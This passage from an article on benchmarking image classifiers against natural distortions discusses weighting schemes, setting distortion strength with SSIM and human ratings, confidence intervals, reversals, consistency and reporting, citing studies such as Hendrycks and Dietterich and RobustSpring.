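with clean images included as one of the types. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness in much this way, as average accuracy over distortions weighted by their approximate frequency in the real world. The mCE doesn't follow that definition, because it weights all 15 types and all five strengths equally before dividing by AlexNet's errors. Shen and colleagues also weight every amount of visual change equally, but note that a tester could choose other weights, for instance to favour heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

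Frequencies are hard to measure, change with the season or the camera, and give little weight to rare conditions in which an error could do serious harm. Suppose 10% of a camera's images have heavy changes and the rest have light ones. Model A from the earlier example gets 76% right and model B gets 67.5%. Per 1,000 images, B makes 5 fewer errors than A on the heavily changed images but 90 more on the lightly changed ones. B would be the better choice only if an error on a heavily changed image did more than 18 times as much harm as an error on a lightly changed one.

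A tester can combine the two approaches by first measuring accuracy for each distortion type at matched quality, then weighting the results by how often each type occurs. The reverse order doesn't work, because a tester can't recover the accuracy for each type from a single weighted average.

### A test procedure

The tester should first list the distortion types that images are likely to have in the intended use. A test for a traffic camera needs motion blur, fog, darkness and compression more than hue rotation. The types should be specific, since two kinds of blur can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. To measure how a network handles unexpected distortions, the test also needs types that are absent from its training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test distortions and supply four extra types, including speckle noise and spatter, for tuning a network before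 the final test.

Next, the tester should set the distortion strengths before running any network. The best method is to have people rate a sample of distorted images on one common scale, then choose strengths with equal average ratings. The Machine Preference Database used levels meant to look equally bad but reported no rating study to confirm that they did. Without ratings, using two quality metrics is safer than using one, because a disagreement between them, such as the one over fog, shows where human judgement is needed.

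*RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for systems that estimate motion and depth, sets distortion strength by SSIM and checks the settings with a small human study. It sets most distortions to an SSIM of 0.7 but noise to 0.2, because those values seemed to look about equally strong. In the study, which covered five distortion types, participants saw each distortion at SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2 and picked the version that was clearly distorted but still plausible. Their choice matched the benchmark's setting 87% of the time. Because the three options were far apart, this supports only a rough match in apparent strength. The result also shows that giving noise and blur the same SSIM would be misleading.

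The tester should then plot accuracy against quality for each distortion type, starting from clean images and including mild damage. The plot should show the measured points as well as any fitted curve. Drenkow and Unberath calculate 95% confidence intervals by resampling their data 1,000 times, and the same method would work here. Each draw should take a photograph together with all its distorted versions, because a classifier's results on versions of the same scene tend to be correlated.

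The measured points can also be checked for reversals, where a distortion does more harm at a lower strength than at a higher one. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that take images and text, found many reversals. Across nine models, glass blur did the most harm at its lowest strength on both sets of questions. But if three strengths were equally harmful and their scores differed only by chance, five of the six possible orders would include a reversal. A tester should therefore flag a reversal only when the difference in scores is larger than its uncertainty.

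Robustness tests should report both accuracy and consistency. Under Gaussian noise, DeiT-B had a higher area score for accuracy than the adversarially trained ConvNeXt but a lower one for consistency. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar split when they counted how often predictions changed between neighbouring frames of slowly changing image sequences. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 made it more accurate on distorted images but less stable on these sequences. Measuring consistency also doesn't require true labels, so an operator can keep measuring it after deployment by distorting incoming images and comparing the predictions.

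Any overall average accuracy should come with the share of each distortion type and strength in it, including clean images. A reader whose images have more fog and less noise can then use those shares and the separate accuracy curves to calculate a different average, and may choose a different network.
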